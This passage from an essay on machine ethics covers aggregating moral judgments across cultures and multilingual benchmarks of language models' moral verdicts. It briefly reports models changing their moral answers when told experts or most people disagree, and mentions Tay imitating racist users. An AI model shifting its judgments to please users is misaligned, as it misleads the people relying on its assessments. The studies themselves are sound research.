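Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights is fairer to the minority, which would win 30% of disputes on average. It also gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have called such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance. Cyclists might object that they could not predict what a car would do.

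A system that makes many decisions could achieve proportional results without a lottery by keeping a record of past disputes and deciding about 30% of them in the minority's favor. This would suit a food charity better than a self-driving car, which may never face a second serious crash. The system would also need to measure how important each dispute is, because otherwise the minority could win only the ones that matter least.

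Another option is to protect whichever group would be worst off. Suppose a 70% majority rates option P at 5 and option Q at 4, while the other 30% rate them at 1 and 3. P has the higher population average, 3.8 to 3.7, but Q wins under a worst-off rule because its lowest rating is 3 and P's is 1. Such a rule gives every group an incentive to exaggerate how bad an option would be for it. Feffer and colleagues warn that a related rule, which minimizes the largest regret of any group, may also be vulnerable to strategic answers. The result also depends on who defines the groups. If the designers count cyclists and drivers together as "road users", the rule cannot protect cyclists from drivers.

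### Three kinds of aggregation

Combining groups' opinions is only one of the steps at which a moral calculus reduces many judgments to one. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation:

- **Value aggregation** combines the good and bad features of an option, as the ADC formula does.
- **Uncertainty aggregation** combines evaluations across different possible facts or moral theories, weighted by how likely each is.
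- **Choice aggregation** combines different people's rankings, as a vote does.

A designer could use uncertainty aggregation to avoid choosing a moral theory. If the designer has 60% confidence in a theory that rates an act 5 and 40% confidence in one that rates it 1, the act's expected rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. But the calculation assumes that a point means the same in both theories, which is as doubtful as assuming it means the same to different groups.

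People can agree about every good and bad feature of an option and still disagree about whether it is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik use the example of a program that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps public-domain material accessible, but harms the child's dignity. If an option needs at least two good features to be permissible, only leaving the photograph up is allowed, but if any bad feature is enough to forbid an option, neither is allowed.

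Baum and Slavkovik argue that public consultation only moves such choices, because someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record their views and which rule combines them. In the kidney study, the public supplied the scores, but the researchers decided that three characteristics were enough and that saving more patients always came first.

Consultation can still be useful, but some methods make the choices easier to see. For example, people can inspect and dispute the Jiminy advisor's priority rules, whereas averaging hides the same kind of decision in the number of people sampled from each group.

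### Filtering intuitions before combining them

The systems above mostly use people's answers as they are, but Cecchini and colleagues propose improving them first. Their hybrid procedure collects moral intuitions from experts and laypeople, filters them for bias, looks for reasons that justify them, and leaves the remaining conflicts to politics.

One proposal is to use moral intuitions rather than personal preferences, because people who judge morally are expected to look for cooperative solutions. This expectation is based on Curry and colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation. Someone who wants a faster commute, for example, might prefer an aggressive car but still judge that cars should give way to children. Researchers would also measure people's confidence in their judgments, to separate intuitions from guesses.

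Researchers filter out biases mainly through the design of their experiments. Telling participants that a question is controversial can reduce overconfidence. Showing them other ways a risky decision could have ended can reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened. To reduce racial prejudice, researchers might show participants pictures of admired African Americans before asking for their judgments.

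Cecchini and colleagues describe this last method as temporarily freeing people from prejudice. But they value intuitions partly because confident judgments tend to be stable and so reflect people's core values. A judgment that someone holds only under laboratory conditions may be better, but it is less clearly their own. An AI system that followed it might not match what that person thinks a week later.

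Researchers then try to connect the intuitions with principles and evidence, and discuss the arguments with one another. Cecchini and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge others' arguments more accurately than their own, so discussion should expose some errors that individuals miss.

They call a disagreement that survives all this a "reasonable intuition conflict". The two intuitions must support opposing cooperative views of how to use an AI system, and both must be provably free of bias and backed by compelling reasons. One of their examples is the conflict between people who want automated driving to improve public transport and people who want it to preserve the freedom of owning a car.

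Politicians would then look for a compromise, which could differ between regions. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the United States may be more receptive to private cars and the European Union to public transport. If all three groups' intuitions passed the filter, politicians would still face the circle of the three manoeuvres, though they would know that prejudice had not caused it.

Savulescu and colleagues propose a more ambitious method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Philosophers seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers have to find the overlap between screened public attitudes and the major ethical theories.

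Cecchini and colleagues agree that such an overlap is desirable, but they doubt that it always exists. They also criticize the method for not specifying which kind of belief to collect or how to remove bias. Their own procedure is more specific on both points, but they say little about the final political step, which they leave for future work. Savulescu and colleagues' method gives policymakers a clearer target, although the result would depend on the ethical theories included. A list limited to Western theories might offer little support for a community's views on purity or collective responsibility, so the community would be overruled on the basis of theories it had no part in choosing.

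### Does the filter decide the cultural question?

Filtering out biases requires distinguishing them from genuine moral differences, and cultures may disagree about which is which. A researcher who starts from individual rights might classify collective guilt as a mistake about who is responsible, while a member of a society that holds families responsible for killings might see it as a reasonable way to make families control their members. If the researcher removes the judgment, the later steps will never treat the disagreement as a reasonable one.

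Cecchini and colleagues openly assume the norms of liberal democracy, including respect for pluralism and human rights. They respond to the objection that this makes their method circular or manipulative by arguing that some moral assumptions are unavoidable. Even describing a moral problem to participants requires researchers to decide which information matters, so no method is completely neutral. They think it better to rely on established democratic and scientific norms than to adopt arbitrary values without noticing. These norms still leave room for disagreement about more specific values and for further debate about what counts as a bias.

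This is a good answer to the demand for complete neutrality, and few people would want a car to copy racial prejudice just because it was common. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving race and ethnicity out of the Moral Machine's dilemmas was itself an ethical choice, so the resulting values did not accurately reflect the culture.

But the procedure would then match only the intuitions that are compatible with liberal democracy, so the answer does not show that it can match people's intuitions across cultures. The filter may remove few judgments about driving styles but many about family, religion or sex. A study that claimed cross-cultural agreement after such filtering would need to report how many judgments it removed in each country. If it removed 5% in one country and 40% in another, the filter could account for much of the agreement.

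The kidney study suggests a partial alternative in which each population chooses its own filter. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out without having to impose that rule themselves. People in other countries could answer the same question about age, family or social status. This would respect cultural differences better, but it would not protect a minority in a country where most people wanted to discriminate against it. A designer could combine the two approaches by fixing a short list of basic rights and letting each population decide the rest.

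### Why should dissenters accept the result?

Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. This standard is hard to meet for people whose views lost. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced values do not meet it on morally controversial questions. They say crowdsourcing gives dissenters neither a good epistemic reason to accept the result, such as evidence that it is correct, nor a good political reason, such as a fair procedure with authority over them.

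The best epistemic defence of following the majority is that individual mistakes cancel out in a large group. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A dissenter who believes that most people share a prejudice therefore has no reason to defer to them. And if moral questions have no measurable answer, as Talat and colleagues argue, it makes no sense to say that a crowd gets closer to the truth this way.

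Following the majority can be defended on political grounds even if the majority is wrong. People who lose a fair election usually accept the result because they had a vote, can campaign to reverse it and have rights that the winners must respect. The Moral Machine offered little of this. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that one of the experiment's authors said its original purpose was purely descriptive, but that several of them later proposed using the data to automate decisions. Users did not vote on whether their answers should govern cars, and people who never visited the website had no say.

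The food-donation system comes closer to meeting Schuster and Kilov's challenge. The participants knew what they were designing, belonged to the groups it affected and could examine their own models before using them. A volunteer who disliked a particular delivery would still have helped make the rule, which gives dissenters a political reason to accept the outcome. A recipient organization that had not taken part would have less reason to accept it.

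Such reasons are harder to offer to everyone affected by a car or a chatbot used in many countries. Baum and Slavkovik want systems whose assumptions people can challenge and revise, and an explicit calculus makes this easier. But publishing a weight is not enough to make it legitimate. Pedestrians who think a car's settings give their safety too little weight also need an authority that will hear their complaint and can change the weight.

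## Tests of language models against human judgments in many languages

Chatbots already give moral advice based on the text and human feedback they were trained on, which makes language models the main alternative to a formal moral calculus. If they already matched people's judgments in every culture, a calculus could add little except transparency. Language models are also the most likely means of applying a calculus, because a situation described in Hindi or Indonesian has to be converted into the ratings or facts that the calculus needs.

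### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Early tests reused the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Takemoto (2024) compared models' answers to such dilemmas with people's. According to *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), that work did not address differences between languages.

Jin and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. They presented the two options in each dilemma in both orders, for a total of 98,440 questions. Because many models avoid choosing whom to kill, each prompt ended with an unfinished answer ("it should save...") for the model to complete. The researchers measured how often each of 19 models spared humans over pets, the young over the old and so on, and compared the results with the choices of Moral Machine users.

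Most of the models, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o-mini, matched human judgments poorly, but they did about as well in minor languages as in major ones. That similarity is only limited reassurance, because the 460 English dilemmas contain only 61 different words, so a model needs little knowledge of a language to answer them and no knowledge of how its speakers live. The test also forces a choice, so a model cannot choose to treat a doctor and a homeless person equally, a problem Bigman and Gray raised about the original experiment.

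### Judgments that change with the language

Later studies use richer dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 freely downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. One of its four datasets, UniMoral, has verdicts from native speakers of each language, so a model working in Hindi is compared with the majority verdict of Hindi speakers. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect match and fall when a model wrongly calls acts permissible or impermissible.

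| Language | F1 score on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation cannot explain these gaps, because the dilemmas and verdicts already existed in all six languages. The lowest score, for Hindi, may be due to some models barely managing the task rather than to a cultural difference. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0.33 if permissible and impermissible acts are equally common in the data.

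Another dataset consists of Chinese dilemmas with verdicts from Chinese annotators. The models scored highest on a Russian translation (0.51), slightly above their score on the Chinese original. If working in a language gave a model access to its speakers' morality, the models should have scored highest in Chinese.

Most tests change the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning at the same time. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two. In one of its stories, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

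Li and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, on 847 stories from an English-language Reddit forum, where users judge whether a poster behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese dataset. They varied whether the story and the model's reasoning were in English or Chinese, testing every combination. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted them by 3.5. A designer could therefore remove much of the variation by making a model always reason in the same language, but choosing English for everyone would also be a choice about values.

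The models were also more lenient than people in both datasets. On average, the 13 models condemned 39.6% of posters in the Reddit stories, compared with 53.6% for the forum's users, and 29.7% in the Chinese stories, compared with 50% in the human data. Switching entirely to Chinese made most models even more lenient. The Chinese baseline is weaker because the researchers converted multiple-choice questions into stories and inferred the human verdicts from the original answers.

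To find out what changes between languages, Li and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to the verdicts:

ln [P(condemn) / P(excuse)] = β₀ + Σ β_d F_d

F_d rates how a story bears on a moral foundation d, such as care or loyalty, and β_d is the weight of that foundation. A change in β₀ alone means the model has become stricter or more lenient about everything, while a change in the β_d means its priorities have changed. Given one condemned story and one excused story, the formula gave the condemned one the higher score about 77% of the time in English and 78% in Chinese.

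The predictions improved when the researchers split authority into two features, one for family and one for institutions. The Reddit stories are mostly about family conflicts and the Chinese ones about institutions. Using a single weight for authority, in this study or in a moral calculus, could therefore make a difference in subject matter look like a difference in culture.

Five language models supplied the ratings F_d, as a model would when applying a moral calculus. Their ratings were within one point of each other about 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale. This agreement among models doesn't show that people would give the same ratings.

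Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one explanation for why models' moral judgments differ between languages. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribery differently from people who don't, and a model could learn this from their texts. Six models rated acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. The ratings varied significantly more between languages than ratings of private matters, such as deceiving a friend, when the scenario only implied the institutional problem, but not when it stated the problem explicitly.

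However, the main planned comparison, between implicit and explicit scenarios, was not significant (p = 0.086). The study also had no human baseline, so the variation may not reflect what Danish or Bengali speakers think. If the effect is real, naming features explicitly, as a calculus does, could remove cultural differences that the designer wanted to keep.

In *Multilingual Large Language Models and Cultural Diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with large population surveys. They asked the model how justifiable acts such as divorce, abortion and cheating on taxes are, using each country's own survey questions and languages. The model's answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they understated the differences between Western and non-Western countries.

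The method is limited because the language of the question was almost the only clue to the country. A question in Spanish, for example, does not show whether the model should answer for Mexico or Argentina. A calculus with weights based on the user's language would have the same problem.

### Indonesian news stories

In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,834 dilemmas in Indonesian news. Pancasila is Indonesia's state philosophy, and its five principles concern religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with four possible actions, and two native speakers checked them. 185 Indonesians took part, with five people answering each question. They tested 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which are newer than most models in the other studies, though companies have since released stronger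 ones.

A model's score on a question is the share of the five people who chose the same action as the model. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.515, and chose the most popular action (or one tied for it) 73% of the time. A model that always chose the most popular action would average 0.616, the highest possible, and Supryadi and colleagues conclude that the gap is significant.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because chance inflates the ceiling when only five people answer. If Indonesians chose among the four actions at random, the most popular one would still get about 50% of the five votes on average, but any model would match only 25% of them on average. A perfect model of Indonesian opinion would therefore also score below 0.616.

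The Indonesian participants also often disagreed with one another. The published agreement statistics imply that two participants chose the same action on only about 40% of the questions. GPT-5.4 matched a given participant about 52% of the time, so its answers predicted a participant's choices better than another participant's answers did.

The score favours popular answers. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 20% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A scores 0.60. A model that chooses each action as often as people do matches the distribution perfectly but scores only 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Supryadi and colleagues describe the score as a measure of alignment with the whole distribution of human choices, but a model can maximize it by always choosing the most popular answer.

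When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from the four options, most proposed a cooperative solution that satisfied everyone, often more than 75% of the time. People's choices were more evenly spread among cooperation, compromise, strict enforcement, giving way and avoiding the conflict. Part of this difference may come from the format, since people had to pick one of four actions, while the models could invent a solution that worked for everyone.

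### The same verdict on different grounds

Most tests assess only the model's verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that test language models on moral questions. Of these, 68 asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers. Only 33 asked for justifications, and none checked whether the justification was related to how the model reached its verdict. Almost all the moral theories behind the tests were Western.

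Machidon and colleagues compared the grounds that models and people selected from the same lists, though they also could not see how models reach a verdict. The leading models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The first two rows of the table below give the overlap between two lists of moral principles, and the last two give the share of comparisons in which both sides chose the same ground. The column for people and models also includes four weaker open models.

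| Type of ground | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why someone deserves something | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with models, and the leading models agreed with one another most. Asking several chatbots would therefore tend to give someone a narrower range of reasons than asking several friends.

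For duties and excuses, people also cited different principles from the models. People cited promise-keeping most often (26.9% of mentions), while models cited it much less and put more emphasis on harm, respect and justice. In one case about fairness, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer who bought a nice truck. All the human judges found this reasonable, but the leading models rejected it. The models seemed to apply a standard of formal entitlement to what people saw as an ordinary exchange of favours.

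Machidon and colleagues do not report how often a person and a model reached the same verdict for different reasons, but their figures allow a rough estimate for excuses. A person and a model described the excuse differently in 46% of comparisons. Judging by the agreement rates elsewhere in the study, their verdicts differed in no more than about 21%. So in at least a quarter of comparisons, they agreed on the verdict but described the excuse differently. The same calculation for two people also gives about a quarter, so the study provides little reason to think that such agreement is much more common between people and models than among people.

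Farid and colleagues looked at whether models' reasons change with the language, as their verdicts do. They had one model classify the reasoning of another, Qwen3.5-27B, by moral theory. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. A human expert checked only 40 of these classifications, all in English or Hindi. If the classifications are right, a model that reaches a different verdict in Arabic than in English is usually applying the same kind of reasoning less predictably, rather than applying a different, Arab morality.

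People in different countries can also agree for different reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one from China stressed public safety and social order. A calculus could match both judgments with quite different weights, but the choice of weights would matter if a company published a true report that caused a panic.

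### Adding explicit values to a model

The most direct test of a calculus would be to give the same model the same cases with and without it, and compare both sets of answers with people's judgments in several cultures. None of the multilingual studies above did this. Supryadi and colleagues came closest when they ran their test a second time with an instruction to answer as an Indonesian guided by the values of Pancasila.

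| Model | Score without Pancasila | Score with Pancasila |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.501 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.473 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.425 | 0.504 |

The instruction slightly lowered most models' scores. Supryadi and colleagues suspect that these models don't understand Pancasila well enough to apply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved a lot, but this may have little to do with values, because the longer instruction may have helped some models answer in the right format. The models had to answer within eight tokens (words or parts of words), and an answer without a valid letter scored zero. One small model scored 0.012 without the instruction, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so it must usually have failed to give a valid letter.

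The experiment is also a weak test of a moral calculus. The five principles have no weights and no rule for resolving conflicts between them, and eight tokens are too few to apply the principles step by step.

Russo and colleagues had more success with values taken from data. Their 1,618 dilemmas come from the same Reddit forum that Li and colleagues used. Without help, the best single models differed by an average of 25 percentage points from the share of people who found an act acceptable, and a panel of ten models differed by 22. Telling the models to answer as users of particular ages and genders did not improve on the best of these results. The models also relied on fewer values than people did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people.

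The researchers then gave the models value profiles based on people's explanations. For each type of dilemma, they counted how often people appealed to each of 60 values. They used these frequencies in a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. If people mention honesty in 30% of their explanations of family disputes and loyalty in 20%, one draw might give honesty 40% and loyalty 10%, and the next might give loyalty more than honesty. The model answers with a different profile each time, so its answers should vary roughly as people's do.

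This improved the match with people by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%. Among these studies, it is the best evidence that explicit values from human data can bring a language model closer to human judgment. But the method supplies only something like weights, with no formula for turning the values in a profile into a verdict, so that step is left to the model. Russo and colleagues also took the values and verdicts from one English-language forum and tested no other community. A cross-cultural test would build profiles in several countries and check whether each country's profile works better there than profiles from elsewhere.

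A ranking of values may also not be enough to determine a verdict. Yao and colleagues asked participants to rank the values that mattered in a situation and then write a response. A language model rated 95.3% of the responses as fitting the participant's values, and 84.5% as still fitting when the researchers swapped the top two values. Order therefore matters, but most responses were compatible with either order. A calculus that uses only the ranking, such as an early version of the Jiminy advisor, would need further rules to derive specific actions from values.

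Adding a moral theory to a model could even make its judgments match people's less closely. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is to predict the probability of each judgment on a question in a given population. The other is to derive a judgment from a theory's principles, with a valid justification. A model that consistently applied Kant's ethics would do well on the second task but badly on the first wherever most people disagree with Kant. The rules that Jiang and colleagues added to Delphi had a similarly mixed effect.

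Other researchers have given language models explicit policies (Rao and colleagues, 2023) or moral theories to apply (Zhou and colleagues, 2024). But Kierans and colleagues point out that every such benchmark uses its own version of the norms. If a model does well with one version of consequentialism and badly with another, we can't tell whether the theory or the wording made the difference. A shared formal vocabulary for moral theories would solve this, and the calculi in machine ethics could be a starting point.

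Instead of using an explicit calculus, developers can train a model further. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models with survey data on general values from the United States, Poland and China. No model was best at representing its home country, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents. The researchers then trained the Polish model on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five demographic groups it represented worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, but the worst-represented groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

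An explicit calculus with separate weights for each country has the advantage that a designer can correct the American weights without changing the Chinese ones.

### Unstable answers and uncertain baselines

A model's answer can also change when the case stays the same. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added a sentence claiming that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. Under strong pressure like this, nine older models changed about 37% of their moral answers. GPT-4o changed 13 to 15%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed over 60%.

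Kim and Flanigan also found that models gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, and concluded that the models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. This conclusion is doubtful. Before any pressure, the models chose the "right" answer only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, yet the questions came from ETHICS, a collection on which Farid and colleagues' models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 in English. There may have been a problem with the selection, format or labels of the questions. If the labels were unreliable, one would expect equal rates of change in both directions. The finding that models change their answers under pressure still stands, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

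Such pressure would not affect a calculus with fixed inputs. But if a language model supplied the inputs, it might lower its rating of an act's harm when a user insisted that everyone considers the act harmless, and this could change the verdict.

Translated questions can be inaccurate or unfamiliar to their readers. Jin and colleagues had people check translation quality in only 44 of the 107 languages. Even a perfect translation can describe a situation that its readers rarely face, such as an American family quarrel retold in Chinese. The Indonesian test avoids this by starting from local news, but that makes its results hard to compare with those from other countries.

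Most of these tests also treat a country or language as a single culture. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and compared their values by country, age, gender, region and ethnicity. On their measure, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 between countries. A single set of weights for Japan would therefore leave out almost as much disagreement as a single set for all four countries.

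The same study casts doubt on setting the weights from a standard values questionnaire, and on using the same weights for every topic. When two values conflicted in a concrete situation, a participant's questionnaire answers predicted which one they would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Across the four countries, participants gave conformity more weight than independence in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about personal life choices.

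The second approach is to have language models simulate survey participants. The simulated participants were less diverse than the real ones, and their answers were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people valued themselves. They also represented adults under 45 better than older people, and Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Weights from simulated surveys would therefore be least accurate for the groups designers are already most likely to overlook.

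## Whether matching intuitions is the right aim

Even if better surveys and models removed all these errors, so that an AI system answered exactly as people in each culture would, it could still give bad answers, because people can be wrong.

### What people believe and what is right

In 1838, Pennsylvania decided to deny Black men the vote, after a constitutional convention backed the change by 77 votes to 45. An AI system that matched the delegates' judgments would have approved. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, use this vote to show that voting is a poor guide to morality. Their general argument is:

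1. Data on people's choices, behaviour and opinions describe what people do and think.
2. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what is right.
3. Therefore, such data alone cannot show that an AI system's verdicts are right.

Inferring how machines ought to behave from the values people hold derives an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. A designer could avoid it by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because most people cheat a little, and nobody wants machines to do the same. People don't even want to share all the values they observe in others.

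They distinguish two kinds of alignment. Mimetic alignment copies what people do, prefer or say, while anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, but an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is.

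Microsoft's chatbot Tay was mimetic, and it began posting racist messages after Twitter users sent it similar ones. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians did better, but it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker call the wheelchair a hybrid because its designers chose well-behaved pedestrians for it to imitate.

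Their own proposal uses popular opinion as a fact, not as an authority. One of its principles is generalization: you may act on your reasons only if you can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. In logical notation, the theft is ethical only if this is true:

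◇ₐP(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)))

C₁(a) means that person a wants the item, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a steals it. The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone with these two reasons believes they justify stealing. P stands for "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ for "a can rationally believe that". The condition fails because if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would improve its security and the thief could no longer get away with it.

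The same principle can lead to different verdicts in different places. In some parts of the world, drivers think it is wrong to join a main road without waiting for a gap, while in others this is acceptable because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Where joining without waiting is the custom, it passes the test, since everyone already does it and traffic still flows. A survey of local drivers would therefore provide a fact needed to apply the principle.

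Custom alone can't make a practice ethical, since slavery was also a custom. But another of their principles forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. Drivers arguably consent to the customs of the road by driving, whereas enslaved people did not consent.

The best reply to the is-ought argument is that intuitions can be evidence of what is right even though they don't make it right. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people "the data of ethics". John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium lets a firm, considered judgment count against a principle. Even a supporter of anchored alignment would presumably doubt a principle that permitted torture for fun.

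Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that irrelevant details influence intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* adds that we can't check whether experts' intuitions are reliable unless we already know the right principles. But scientists are in a similar position when they test a theory with instruments whose reliability depends on other theories. The objections are good reasons to check intuitions against one another and against principles, but not to ignore intuitions.

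However, the reply supports considered judgments, not quick intuitions. If it is right, matching intuitions is useful only to the extent that they survive reflection, and a good system would sometimes disagree with most people.

### Cases that the rules miss

A formal calculus may be unable to match even considered judgments. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, follows Aristotle in arguing that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules. Applied to a calculus, the argument is:

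1. A formal moral calculus reaches its verdicts by applying fixed rules mechanically.
2. Whatever the rules are, there will be cases in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong to a morally mature person, even if that person's views have not changed.
3. Therefore, no calculus can match that person's judgments in every case.

In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Concern for friends explains the choice, but on another evening a different concern might matter more. McDowell denies that anyone can rank such concerns in advance for every situation. A good person instead sees which fact matters most in each case.

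McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires someone to stay, he says, the situation "silences" the danger, so that it gives them no reason to leave, not even an outweighed one. A plain weighted sum can't represent this, since it always deducts something for danger.

McDowell argues that consistent judgments need not come from a hidden formula. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who adds 2 each time until reaching 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is the same procedure. No finite series of correct answers can rule this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people continue in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If that sense differs between cultures, two communities could accept the same moral rule and apply it differently to new cases.

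Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, particularism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. An ADC formula that always lowers the deed rating for breaking a law would misjudge the protest.

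A formula with interaction terms, which the ADC experiments also seem to require, can handle such reversals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason for making it, a reason against, or no reason at all. Let F be 1 if the remark is funny and O be 1 if it is offensive, with each otherwise 0:

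score = 2F − O − 3(F × O)

Humour adds 2 points to an inoffensive remark but takes 1 point off an offensive one, perhaps because the laughter humiliates the victim further. If the penalty for combining humour with offence were 2 points instead of 3, humour would make no difference to an offensive remark, which is what McDowell means by silencing. Reversals and silencing therefore rule out a calculus that only adds a fixed weight for each feature, but they don't rule out every calculus.

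The particularist can answer that each exception has its own exceptions. An offensive joke may be fine if the speaker is mocking their own group, and this requires a term that combines three features. A formula with a term for every combination of 10 yes-or-no features has 1,024 terms, and one with 20 features has over a million. Such a formula would amount to a list of verdicts for every situation, and a designer could complete it only by already knowing the verdicts.

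Generalists, who believe that morality depends on principles, reply that the exceptions follow a pattern. Kant arguably held that making someone happy counts in an act's favour only if the moral law allows that happiness and the means to it. The moral importance of happiness would then vary according to a rule. Some generalists argue that people can judge new cases reliably only if a limited number of features matter and a limited number of conditions change how they matter. *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) raises the related worry that radical particularism would allow an enormous range of considerations to be reasons.

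In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) adds that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. Illegality might matter only because breaking a law usually harms people or is unfair to those who obey it, and these deeper reasons might never reverse. Crisp also thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

The generalist reply is convincing for narrow tasks. On the Moral Machine's dilemmas, a simple formula was nearly as accurate as a neural network, though the game included only features its designers had chosen. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of features to consider, so McDowell's second premise is much more plausible in its case. This may favour language models, which learn mostly from examples, as McDowell thinks people learn morality.

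### Where intuitions come from

Reflection may fail to correct an error that everyone shares. In Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, a thought experiment illustrates the problem. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, but then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but it is no longer justified. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply similar reasoning to morality:

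1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's moral values.
2. Natural selection favours values that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those values are correct.
3. Therefore, people's moral values are unjustified.

Agreement between cultures does not answer this argument, because a bias that all humans inherited would appear in every country's survey. A debunker would expect the finding that 60 societies all value cooperation. Prejudice creates the same problem on a smaller scale. People who grew up hearing that women should not do certain jobs would probably believe it whether or not it was true.

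Some philosophers reply that the argument would also cast doubt on our other beliefs, because evolution influenced those too. But accurate beliefs about predators help people survive, and it is less clear that accurate moral beliefs do.

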